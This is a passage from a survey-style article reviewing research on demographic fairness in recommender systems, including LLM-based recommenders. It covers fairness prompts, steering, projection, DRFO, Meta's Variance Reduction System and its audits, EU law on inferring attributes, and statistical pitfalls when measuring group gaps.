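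Deldjoo and Di Noia tested ChatGPT on 150 users from MovieLens and 150 from Last.fm, describing each user by ten items. They report that gaps between groups are consistently 3 to 10 times smaller under their measure, which counts only recommended items that appear in the held-out data. This isn't true of all their results. When the ten films were a random sample of the user's history, the gap between the sexes (SNSR) was 0.001 by ordinary similarity and 0.021 by their measure. Their measure also gives much lower similarities overall, since few recommended films appear in the held-out data, and low similarities leave less room for a gap.

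They also found larger gaps when they combined sex and age. With each user's top-rated films in the prompt, the SNSR was 0.064 for sex, 0.079 for age and 0.129 for the six combinations. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six averages tends to be wider than the gap between two, especially when 150 users are split six ways.

The objection is persuasive if the aim is equity, but supporters of independence don't have to accept it, because some users don't want their gender to affect their recommendations at all.

 

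*A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness in Large Language Model Recommender* (2024) points out that how unfair a system looks depends on the list researchers use as a baseline, and that a neutral prompt may itself produce a list suited to men.

### Asking the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested this on news and job recommendations, with 300 users for each. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). In each prompt, they listed ten articles or jobs from the user's history and asked for five more.

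People looking for jobs rarely state their gender, so Rotar and colleagues used implicit cues. They replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". They then added one of three instructions. The first told the model it was an unbiased recommender, the second asked it to reflect on possible biases, and the third also named the attribute to be fair about. The table shows the SNSR for job recommendations, where lower is better.

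| Instruction | Gender: Gemma | Gender: Llama | Gender: Mistral | Age: Gemma | Age: Llama | Age: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.354 |
| Unbiased role | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.366 | 0.337 | 0.370 |
| Reflect on bias | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.139 | 0.286 |
| Name the attribute | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.360 | 0.191 | 0.293 |

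The instructions reduced the age gap in eight of nine cases but increased the gender gap in seven of nine. The 74% improvement that Rotar and colleagues highlight is their best case, in which asking Llama to reflect on bias cut the SNSV for age from 0.208 to 0.054.

That improvement probably came with a drop in recommendation quality. The paper's text and table assign the quality scores to different instructions, but on either reading, Llama's recommendations for "a senior citizen" were at least 13% worse at matching the jobs users later applied for than they were without the instruction.

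SNSR can make recommendations look very fair even when mentioning a sensitive attribute changes most of them. In the news results, mentioning any age role changed nearly the whole list, so all the similarities were close to zero. The SNSR scores for age were therefore almost zero too, with every model and instruction.

Instructions can also overcorrect. When the prompt said "her" and told the model to be fair about gender, the models recommended mostly news about women, such as women's sports and achievements. The lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. Rotar and colleagues think naming the attribute made the models more sensitive to it, and asking for reflection on bias in general gave the most neutral wording. They measured overcorrection by counting gendered words in headlines, which wouldn't work for job titles, so the study doesn't show whether the same thing happens with job recommendations.

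The experiment paired every user with every cue, whatever the user's actual gender or age. This isolates the effect of the cue, but it can't resolve Deldjoo and Di Noia's objection. To find out whether a cue improves personalisation, researchers would have to pair each user with the cue that matches their actual gender or age and check whether the recommendations get better.

### Hidden differences behind similar lists

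An LLM can produce similar recommendation lists for two prompts even though it processed them differently. Each of its layers turns the prompt into a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state. FairGap compares the two prompts' hidden states at four depths in the model and gives more weight to the depths where a simple classifier can best predict the attribute.

Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the shift in hidden states and the shift in the recommendation lists, averaging from 0.04 to 0.22 depending on the dataset and attribute. For some users, the hidden states changed a lot while the recommendations stayed much the same, so a test of the lists alone would miss the change.

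It is unclear how concerning this is. The prompts contain different words, so the hidden states must differ somewhat, and a user who gets the same list has not yet been disadvantaged. The measurements are also fragile. With Llama 8B on MovieLens, the correlation for gender was −0.24, 0.06 or 0.18 depending on which part of the prompt the hidden states came from. Lu and colleagues also sorted users into four groups by whether their hidden and visible shifts were high or low. They rejected any cut-off that left a group empty, so they were bound to find some users with a large hidden shift and a small visible one.

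Their experiment with activation steering, which changes the hidden states while the model is running, is more informative. They removed the direction that separates women from men, a step similar to the correction Islam and colleagues applied to user vectors. On MovieLens, steering Qwen3-32B cut the shift in the hidden states by a factor of 7.8, but the shift in the lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. Steering a smaller Qwen model also increased the shift in its lists, for both films and books.

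One plausible explanation is that removing the direction disrupts other processing, so small differences between prompts have larger and less predictable effects. Whatever the cause, making gender harder to find inside a model can make its recommendations depend more on gender. Lu and colleagues also list results for other models and for improved prompts, but several of those figures are estimates, not measurements.

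### Preparing the fine-tuning data

An operator who fine-tunes a model can choose the examples it learns from. Goksu and colleagues used equal numbers of training examples from women and men, then did the same for users under 35 and users aged 35 or over, keeping the total at 99,900. To balance gender, they drew about 36 examples from each woman's history and 14 from each man's. In a separate test, they added 7,683 questions and answers about film genres and plots.

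The study measured the hit rate, which is the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their ten recommendations. Its prompts did not mention gender or age.

| Training data | Hit rate | Gender gap (percentage points) | Age gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.47% | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 | not reported |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | not reported | 0.38 |
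| With film knowledge | 12.24% | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Balancing by gender seems to have backfired, possibly because resampling adds little new information about women. Film knowledge seems more promising, perhaps because it helps the model match films to a user's viewing history without relying on what similar users watched.

But all of these gaps are small enough to be noise. The test had 1,375 women and 3,620 men, and with hit rates around 12%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of one percentage point. Goksu and colleagues also trained each version only once. Writing titles as "Matrix, The" instead of "The Matrix" affected accuracy more than any of the fairness measures did. It raised the hit rate from 10.67% to 12.47%, possibly because fewer titles then began with the same word.

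### Choosing items with a fairness penalty

*FAIDER* changes how the system picks items from the model's suggestions, without changing the model itself. It needs the probability the model gives each candidate item, but no access to the model's internal numbers.

1. Before the system goes live, collect reference recommendations for users whose gender is known.
2. For a new user, find reference users of another gender with very similar histories.
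3. Build the list one item at a time. For each candidate, measure how far the list would then be in meaning from those users' recommendations, taking the largest distance.
4. Add the candidate with the highest value of $\log p - \lambda\Delta$, where $p$ is its probability, $\Delta$ is the distance and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight.
5. When the list is complete, check whether its distance exceeds a fixed threshold. If so, raise $\lambda$ for the next user, and otherwise lower it slightly.

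Suppose film A has a log-probability of −1.0 and a distance of 0.9, while film B has −1.2 and 0.5. Without a penalty, the system picks A. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores −1.9 and B scores −1.7, so it picks B.

The target violation rate in the experiments was 5% of lists. Each violation raised $\lambda$ by 0.0475 and each acceptable list lowered it by 0.0025, so one violation cancelled out 19 acceptable lists. A stricter version rejects any item that takes the list over the threshold, and returns nothing if no items are left.

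The table shows results on MovieLens for two models with 8 billion parameters. Disparity is the average distance between a user's two recommendation lists when only the stated gender changes. UP5 hides the attribute by training a short sequence of numbers that is placed before the prompt. FACTER rewrites the prompt after it detects violations.

| Method | Qwen3: NDCG | Qwen3: disparity | Llama 3.1: NDCG | Llama 3.1: disparity |
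|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.458 | 0.742 | 0.402 | 0.701 |
| UP5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 0.374 | 0.556 |
| FACTER | 0.445 | 0.591 | 0.382 | 0.440 |
| *FAIDER*, strict | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.371 | 0.398 |
| *FAIDER*, penalty | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.397 | 0.243 |

With Llama, the penalty version cut disparity by 65% and lowered NDCG by about 1%. The strict version cut disparity less and lowered NDCG more. This can happen because the threshold applies to the distance from other users' recommendations, not to the difference between one user's two lists.

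These are the best results of any LLM remedy here, but the system chose from a supplied set of candidates, which is easier than the full method's intended task of choosing from items the model proposes itself. The method's guarantee on the violation rate also holds only if a large enough penalty always leads to an acceptable list, which no penalty can do when all the candidates are bad. The paper acknowledges that similar lists are not the same as equal benefit, and it doesn't report NDCG separately for women and men, so the penalty could have made one group's recommendations worse without the results showing it.

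### Projection and gated adapters

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, remove the attribute from the vector that summarises the prompt inside the model. They train a simple classifier to predict gender from this vector, remove the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeat until it can no longer predict gender well. If the rows of $W$ are the directions found so far, the matrix that removes them all is

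$$P = I - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W .$$

A simple classifier can miss curved patterns, so Cui and colleagues first extend the vector with thousands of extra numbers computed from it with cosine functions. Patterns that were curved in the original vector can become straight in the longer one. The rest of the model still takes a vector of the original length, so they keep only the part of $P$ that acts on the original numbers. In theory, this weakens the method, because if a classifier relied equally on the original and the extra numbers, the shortened matrix would halve the gender signal along that direction instead of removing it.

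Removing several attributes can also remove useful information about taste. The gated adapter is a small trainable add-on meant to limit this loss. Its first gate sets the strength of the projection for each attribute, depending on the user's prompt. Its second gate controls small corrections to the model that restore information useful for recommending. Cui and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. The hit rate below is the share of users whose actual next film ranked first among 100 candidates. Leakage is how far a new classifier's AUC was from 0.5, in percentage points.

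| Version, on MovieLens 1M | Hit rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 21.9 for gender, 17.8 on average |
| Gender removed | 39.7% | 0.9 for gender |
| Gender, age and occupation removed | 56.1% | 0.2 on average |

Removing three attributes reduced accuracy much less than removing one, which is unexpected. This is probably because the adapter belongs to the part of the method designed for several attributes. If so, the projection alone greatly reduces accuracy, and the adapter restores most of what is lost.

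Cui and colleagues aim for counterfactual fairness, but they measure only whether a classifier can predict the attribute from the vector. Vassøy and colleagues found that such scores are poor indicators of how equal the recommendations are, and the steering experiment in FairGap shows that one can even improve while the other worsens. Unlike steering, Cui and colleagues' method trains the model to adjust after the projection, so it may avoid this problem. Testing its recommendation lists with paired prompts would show whether it does.

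### What small open models can show

Apart from the ChatGPT tests in *CFaiRLLM* and Pagan and colleagues' study of authors, all of these experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 34 billion parameters. Researchers use open models because steering and projection require access to a model's internal numbers, and small models because they take little enough compute to run thousands of times. Lu and colleagues leave the leading closed models to future work.

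The results therefore show that these problems and remedies exist, but the effects may differ in size in larger commercial systems. A more capable model might more reliably follow an instruction to be fair, but it might also be better at inferring gender from a pronoun or a history. Even among models of similar size, naming gender in the instruction roughly tripled the gap for jobs with Gemma and cut it by about two-thirds with Llama.

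FairGap offers a limited comparison by model size, between a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from different generations. The larger model's lists shifted less than the smaller model's in four of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, and more in the other five.

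## Balancing groups when users' attributes are unknown

Almost every remedy described so far requires knowing users' sex, age or ethnicity, at least for the people in the training data. Few platforms have reliable records of these attributes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin et al., 2025) reports that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta's platforms. Some operators are not allowed to ask for this information. American lenders, for example, have to treat applicants fairly without collecting data on their race, religion or sex.

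### Guessing the missing attribute

An operator can guess the attributes it doesn't know. For gender, it trains a classifier on users who have stated theirs, applies it to everyone else and treats the guesses as facts. Resheff and colleagues' classifier guessed gender correctly for 77.8% of MovieLens users, so an error rate of about 20% is realistic.

Suppose a service has 100 women and 100 men. The women's lists have an average NDCG of 0.30 and the men's 0.40, a gap of 0.10. The classifier mislabels 20 women and 20 men at random.

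| Label | Who has it | Average NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| "Woman" | 80 women, 20 men | 0.32 |
| "Man" | 80 men, 20 women | 0.38 |

The measured gap is 0.06, so 40% of the true gap has disappeared. For two groups of equal size and an error rate $e$ in each,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2e)\times\text{true gap}.$$

An operator that knows the error rate can reverse this by dividing 0.06 by 0.6.

The shrinkage is much worse for small groups. If 5% of users belong to an ethnic minority and the classifier mislabels 20% of each group, 19 of every 23 people it assigns to the minority are really in the majority. The measured gap is then only 16% of the true one.

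Dividing by $1-2e$ also fails when the errors aren't random. A classifier that relies on viewing histories will tend to mislabel women whose tastes look typically male, and the recommender may serve these women unusually badly or well. With a true gap of 0.10, the measured gap is 0.012 if the 20 mislabelled women average 0.18 and the other 80 average 0.33, but 0.108 if those averages are 0.42 and 0.27. Guessed labels can therefore hide or exaggerate a gap, as Wang and colleagues warn about weak proxies in general.

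### Training that allows for wrong guesses

Wrong labels also cause a fairness penalty to equalise the wrong groups. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among many plausible versions of the data. Its method, DRFO, aims for equal average predictions across groups, a form of independence.

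DRFO starts from the guessed labels and considers every distribution close to them. It measures closeness by total variation distance, the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Let $\hat Q^{(s)}$ be the distribution of records from users guessed to be in group $s$, and let $Q^{(s)}$ be the distribution for those who really are. Shi and colleagues prove that

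$$TV\big(Q^{(s)},\hat Q^{(s)}\big)\le \rho_s=\Pr(\hat S\neq S\mid S=s),$$

provided that the classifier puts the right overall share of users in each group. So if the classifier mislabels 20% of women, moving at most 20% of the weight is enough to reach the true distribution. The operator estimates $\rho_s$ from users whose gender it knows but did not use to train the classifier. Training then solves

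$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde Q^{(s)}:\,TV(\tilde Q^{(s)},\hat Q^{(s)})\le\rho_s}\ L(\theta)+\sum_s\lambda_s\Big|\eta_k^{(s)}A_k^{(s)}+\eta_m^{(s)}A_{\tilde Q}^{(s)}-A\Big| .$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss and $A$ is the average prediction for everyone. $A_k^{(s)}$ is the average for users known to be in the group, and $A_{\tilde Q}^{(s)}$ is the average for the unlabelled users under the weighting $\tilde Q^{(s)}$. The two $\eta$s are the shares of the group's records with known and guessed labels, and $\lambda_s$ is the penalty weight.

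Suppose all the labels are guesses, the overall average is 0.5, and the five records labelled "woman" have predictions of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The women's average is also 0.5, so an ordinary penalty would be zero. With $\rho = 0.2$, DRFO can move one record's worth of weight. If it moves the weight from the 0.4 to a prediction of 0.9 labelled "man", the women's average rises to 0.6 and the penalty becomes 0.1. DRFO alternates between finding reweightings that raise the penalty and adjusting the recommender to reduce the penalty under those reweightings.

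Shi and colleagues hid the gender of some users on MovieLens 1M and on Tenrec, a dataset of reactions to videos on Tencent's platforms. The table shows the difference between women's and men's average predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no fairness method, this difference was 0.0225 on MovieLens and 0.0068 on Tenrec.

| Users with known gender | Penalty on known users only | Penalty with guessed labels | DRFO |
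|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 10% | 0.0159 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 |
| MovieLens, 50% | 0.0058 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 |
| MovieLens, 90% | 0.0013 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Tenrec, 10% | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0.0019 |
| Tenrec, 50% | 0.0053 | 0.0073 | 0.0013 |
| Tenrec, 90% | 0.0051 | 0.0013 | 0.0009 |

DRFO did best wherever half or more of the labels were missing. On Tenrec, where gender was harder to guess, using the penalty with guessed labels was worse than using no penalty until most labels were known. In another test, Shi and colleagues flipped some of the true labels. Once more than 20% were wrong, guessing was no better than applying the penalty only to users with known gender.

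DRFO reduces accuracy by more than the percentage change in RMSE suggests. With 10% of labels known on Tenrec, it raised RMSE by 2%, from 0.450 to 0.459. But ratings there are only 0 or 1, and predicting the same average for everybody would give an RMSE of about 0.499. DRFO therefore lost nearly a fifth of matrix factorisation's improvement over that baseline. On MovieLens, it lost about 7% of the improvement.

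The gap in predicted ratings that DRFO closed on MovieLens also mostly reflected a gap in actual ratings. Women's actual ratings, converted to 0 or 1, averaged 0.0205 higher than men's, close to the predicted difference of 0.0225. Closing the gap therefore improves independence but not equity.

For users who refuse to let the service guess their gender, DRFO assigns random labels and sets $\rho$ to 1. This allows any weighting of their records, including one that puts all the weight on a single prediction. A recommender could meet the fairness requirement under every weighting only by giving all of these records the same score, so the penalty has to be weak enough that training does not fully enforce it.

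FairLISA, a 2023 method, extends adversarial training to users with missing labels. It trains an adversary to predict the attribute from the vectors of users whose attribute is known. The recommender learns to hide the attribute in those users' vectors. For all other users, it learns to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible, which requires no label. This avoids storing guesses about users' attributes, but it works only if the same patterns reveal the attribute in users who state it and in those who don't.

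That assumption may often be wrong. Shi and colleagues hid labels at random, but real people choose whether to disclose theirs. Wang and colleagues note that some applicants withhold their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the opposite sex, because they fear discrimination. On a job site, the women who disclose their gender might then include few of those applying for engineering jobs, who may be the women the operator most needs to check on.

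### Measuring unfairness without attributes

Another option is to compare individuals instead of groups. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), is the average difference in recommendation quality between pairs of users, weighted by how similar the users are:

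$$\text{PUF}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<u'}\text{sim}(u,u')\,\big|S(u)-S(u')\big| .$$

Here $m$ is the number of users, $S$ is a quality score such as NDCG, and the similarity runs from 0 to 1 according to how much the users' histories overlap. The sum counts each pair once. (The paper's printed formula counts each pair twice, which would double the average.)

Suppose Dana and Eve have a similarity of 0.8, and Finn has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Dana's list scores 0.6, and Eve's and Finn's lists each score 0.2. Dana and Eve contribute 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, Dana and Finn contribute 0.04, and Eve and Finn contribute nothing. PUF is 0.36 / 3 = 0.12, and nearly all of it comes from Dana and Eve, who have similar histories but get very different results.

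Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF by giving every user a good list, then replacing the lists of 10% more users with irrelevant items at each step. PUF rose as the lists became more unequal in quality, then fell as they all became equally bad. Apart from the standard deviation, which ignores similarity, the existing measures either followed the fall in overall quality or barely changed.

PUF scores are hard to interpret. Most users have little in common, so the scores are tiny, at most 0.0003 on one video dataset. Inaccurate recommenders also tend to look fair. On that dataset, ItemKNN recommended something relevant to only 4% of users, compared with 12% for UserKNN, but ItemKNN had the better PUF score. On three of the four datasets, ranking the seven recommenders by PUF roughly reversed their order by accuracy. PUF also doesn't show which group is worse off, and whether individual measures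 can replace group measures is a separate question.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta corrects for race in the delivery of some adverts, although it has no record of users' race. In June 2022, the US government sued the company, alleging that it used discriminatory algorithms to choose who saw housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta settled within a week, paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta launched the VRS for US housing adverts in January 2023 and extended it to US job and credit adverts that October.

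#### Estimating race

Users report their own gender, but Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

$$\Pr(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, place})\propto\Pr(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\times\Pr(\text{place}\mid\text{race}).$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a particular postal area. The weights are then 0.6 for white and 1.2 (0.4 × 3) for Black, so someone with that surname in that area has a two-thirds chance of being Black. This person passes Meta's 50% probability threshold, with a one-third chance of error.

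Meta totals the estimates for each advert and adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals. Its user database contains neither stated nor estimated race, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks compliance with the settlement.

#### Comparing audiences and adjusting bids

The VRS compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advert views, from any advertiser, that went to the targeted users in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of views of this particular advert. The "variance", which is not the statistical quantity of that name, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

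$$V=\tfrac12\sum_g\big|\text{eligible}_g-\text{delivered}_g\big| .$$

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible views but men get 40% of the advert's views, the variance is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men. The system ignores how interested each group is in the advert, so it aims for independence.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own account of the system, describes how it changes ad delivery.

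1. When a user is about to see an advert, the candidates compete in an auction. An advert's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a score for quality.
2. For a housing advert, a controller takes in a vector that summarises the user's behaviour, along with a record of which groups have had too few views so far.
3. If showing the advert to this user would probably reduce the variance, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed number above 1. In one version, it otherwise multiplies the bid by a number below 1.
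4. The highest total bid wins, and the system periodically updates its count of who has seen the advert.

An advert with a bid of 2.0 and a quality score of 0.5 has a total of 2.5, so it would lose to a rival with a total of 3.0. Multiplying the advert's bid by 1.5 raises its total to 3.5, and it wins.

The controller never receives the user's gender or race. It learns from the totals which kinds of vector tend to belong to under-represented groups. It therefore depends on the same demographic information hidden in the vectors that adversarial filters try to remove, and would have little information to use if those filters succeeded.

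In a two-week trial, the version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the number of adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for gender and 30% for race.

#### Targets and results

The settlement sets the share of housing adverts that must stay within each limit. These are the targets and the results in Guidehouse's fifth report, which covers May to August 2024.

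| Limit on variance | 300 or more views: target | Result | Over 1,000 views: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, although about one advert in six still exceeded the 10% limit for race. When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

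Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied, so it checked the arithmetic more than the underlying data. It found in tests on synthetic data that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for race, but it accepted the threshold as standard practice.

Errors in estimated race can make an advert look compliant when it is not. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the eligible views belong to Black users and half to white users, and that BISG misclassifies 20% of each group. If Black users get 34% of an advert's views, the true variance is 16%. Their measured share is 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 66% = 40.4%, so the measured variance is 9.6%, just within the limit. Any error of this kind favours Meta because it lowers the measured variance.

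#### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the VRS by buying 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as hair care and golf. They declared one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the VRS on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was always above 10% without the VRS and always below 10% with it.

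They had to estimate the eligible ratio by averaging the delivery of the adverts that used the VRS, so those adverts look close to the target almost by construction. The result is still informative because very different adverts ended up with similar audiences.

With the VRS on, delivery became more even, but adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advert. The settlement doesn't forbid this levelling down. Imana and colleagues also tested a way of splitting an advert's budget that reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS, so the loss seems avoidable.

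Imana and colleagues identify two other weaknesses in the targets. The first is that the settlement counts views instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The second is that it gives every advert above the minimum equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. They don't show that Meta does this.

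The VRS seems to have a weaker effect on job and credit adverts, which Meta included voluntarily. About 43% of the users shown the hair advert were Black when it was declared as a housing advert, compared with 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit advert and 60–65% with the VRS off. The evidence is limited because the test used one advert and three audiences, but Meta has no legal targets to meet for jobs and credit.

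### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the rule also covers data that reveal such information indirectly, so an estimate of ethnicity based on surnames would probably be covered.

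Gender and age are not on the list, so a European film service that wants to compare women and men needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data. Shi and colleagues describe the GDPR as requiring consent before a platform models users' profiles, but consent is one of several possible grounds for using attributes outside the list.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process the protected categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from third parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. High-risk systems include those that target job adverts, but not ordinary film or music recommenders.

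In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, with similar safeguards. If this is adopted, a music service could check its recommendations by ethnicity without relying on consent. An operator should check the Act's current text before using the extended permission.

### Should platforms infer attributes at all?

Inferring users' attributes can violate their privacy. Someone who leaves the gender field blank may have done so on purpose, and guessing their gender with a classifier overrides that choice. A stored guess can also leak, or an advertiser could use it to exclude the people the guess was meant to protect. Shi and colleagues point out that more accurate guesses make the privacy problem worse, since a perfect classifier would reveal what every user had withheld.

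The categories also leave people out. A classifier that chooses between "woman" and "man" is always wrong about a non-binary user, however low its overall error rate. Meta's calculation omits views by people of unknown gender, and it has only four racial groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. An advert that reached many Asian Americans and no Native Americans could have a variance of zero, because both are counted as "other".

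The best argument for estimating users' attributes is that a platform can't correct a disparity it never measures. Without estimates of race, neither Meta nor the Justice Department could have set a target for ad delivery by race. Refusing to estimate attributes also doesn't make the system neutral, just as deleting the gender column doesn't.

This reply justifies measuring groups more clearly than it justifies labelling individuals. To find a gap, an operator needs only group totals, as in Meta's system, or a sample of volunteers. If NDCG has a standard deviation of about 0.2, as in Rampisela and colleagues' tests on Last.fm, 1,000 women and 1,000 men are enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.02. Volunteers may differ from other users, but they chose to answer, and the operator can offer them more than two options. Re-ranking each person's list by guessed gender or ethnicity is harder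 to defend, especially for films, where little is at stake and the operator could ask the user.

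## Why group differences are hard to measure on sparse data

Even an operator that knows every user's gender and age can mismeasure the gap between groups. An offline test counts a recommendation as correct only if the user happened to rate or click that item, and most users have rated or clicked very few items.

### Preferences that nobody recorded

Suppose every user likes 20 films, and a recommender shows each user ten films, five of which they like, so men and women get equally good lists. But the test data includes ten of the films each man likes and only two of the films each woman likes. If these are a random sample of the films they like, each liked film in the list has a 50% chance of counting as a hit for a man and a 10% chance for a woman. The table shows the expected scores, assuming that the liked films appear at random positions in the list.

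| Measure | True score, both groups | Measured, men | Measured, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the list that is relevant) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| NDCG | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Recall (share of relevant films that are in the list) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Precision makes the men's lists look five times as good as the women's. NDCG shrinks this false gap but doesn't remove it, because it compares each list with the best possible one. For a woman, the best possible list has her two recorded films at the top, but her actual hits could be anywhere in the ten. Recall is accurate for both groups. Another simple fix is to draw the same number of test films from every user, which makes all three measures equal for women and men but discards data.

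Both fixes rely on the recorded films being a random sample, which they rarely are. People tend to rate popular films or films a system has shown them, and recommenders favour the same films. Suppose each of the five good recommendations is three times as likely to be in a woman's test data as each of the 15 films she likes that the system left out. On average, one of her two recorded films is in the list, so her expected recall is 0.5. If the men's recorded films are still a random sample, their recall stays at 0.25, and women seem to get much better lists.

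Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, describe the problem with a simple model of clicks. A user clicks on an item only if she both sees it and likes it, so

$$\Pr(\text{click}) = \theta \times \gamma ,$$

where $\theta$ is the chance that she sees it and $\gamma$ is the chance that she likes it. If half of women like each of two films, but 80% have seen one film on the site and 10% have seen the other, the click rates are 40% and 5%. A test that treats clicks as preferences will conclude that women like the first film eight times as much.

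Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each click by $\theta$, which gives 50% for both films. The correction is right on average but can be very noisy. Each click on the rarely seen film counts as ten clicks, so a single accidental click can change the result for a small group. Saito and colleagues also propose a version that limits the largest weights, which reduces noise but adds some bias. They use the weights to train recommenders, but the same weights can correct a test score.

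The operator also has to estimate $\theta$, often with the help of a small randomised trial in which users see items chosen at random. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, warn that the estimate can still be wrong for particular groups. A common method calculates the chance that a liked item is in the data as

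$$\Pr(\text{recorded}\mid\text{liked})=\frac{\Pr(\text{liked}\mid\text{recorded})\,\Pr(\text{recorded})}{\Pr(\text{liked})}$$

and takes $\Pr(\text{liked})$ from the trial's overall average. Suppose that women like 20% of items and men like 40%. In both groups, 4% of user-item pairs have a record, and 60% of the records are positive. The true chance is 12% for women and 6% for men, but the overall average of 30% gives 8% for everyone. The weighted test then credits women with 1.5 times as many good recommendations as they really got, and men with only 0.75 times as many.

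Wang and colleagues report that their method, which needs no trial, improved both fairness and accuracy on synthetic and real data. A more direct remedy is a trial with enough women and men to estimate each group's average separately. If a service can persuade a random sample of users from each group to rate randomly chosen items, it can use those ratings as the test data and avoid the weights.

### Differences due to chance

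Even with a fair sample of everyone's preferences, two groups that get equally good recommendations will almost never have exactly the same average score. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) give figures for checking how large these chance differences can be. They tested four open language models as recommenders, each with two prompts, on films, jobs and music. They divided the 620 MovieLens test users into 12 subgroups by gender, age band and whether the person was working. The subgroups had between 2 and 279 members, with a median of 31.

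The most accurate model had an average NDCG of 0.231. The standard deviation was 0.330 across individual users and 0.055 across the 12 subgroup averages. Individual scores varied so much partly because only 38% of users had a hit in their ten recommendations and the rest scored zero.

The study doesn't calculate how much of the spread between subgroups could be chance, but a rough estimate is easy. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a group's measured average and its true average, is

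$$\frac{0.330}{\sqrt{31}} \approx 0.06$$

for a subgroup of median size. That is about the same as the reported spread of 0.055, so the spread is no evidence that any subgroup gets better recommendations than another.

The F statistics that Rampisela and colleagues report support the same conclusion. The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and it averages about 1 when the groups differ only by chance. For this model on MovieLens, it was 0.468. The highest value in the eight MovieLens tests was 1.645, below the threshold of about 1.8 for statistical significance at the 5% level.

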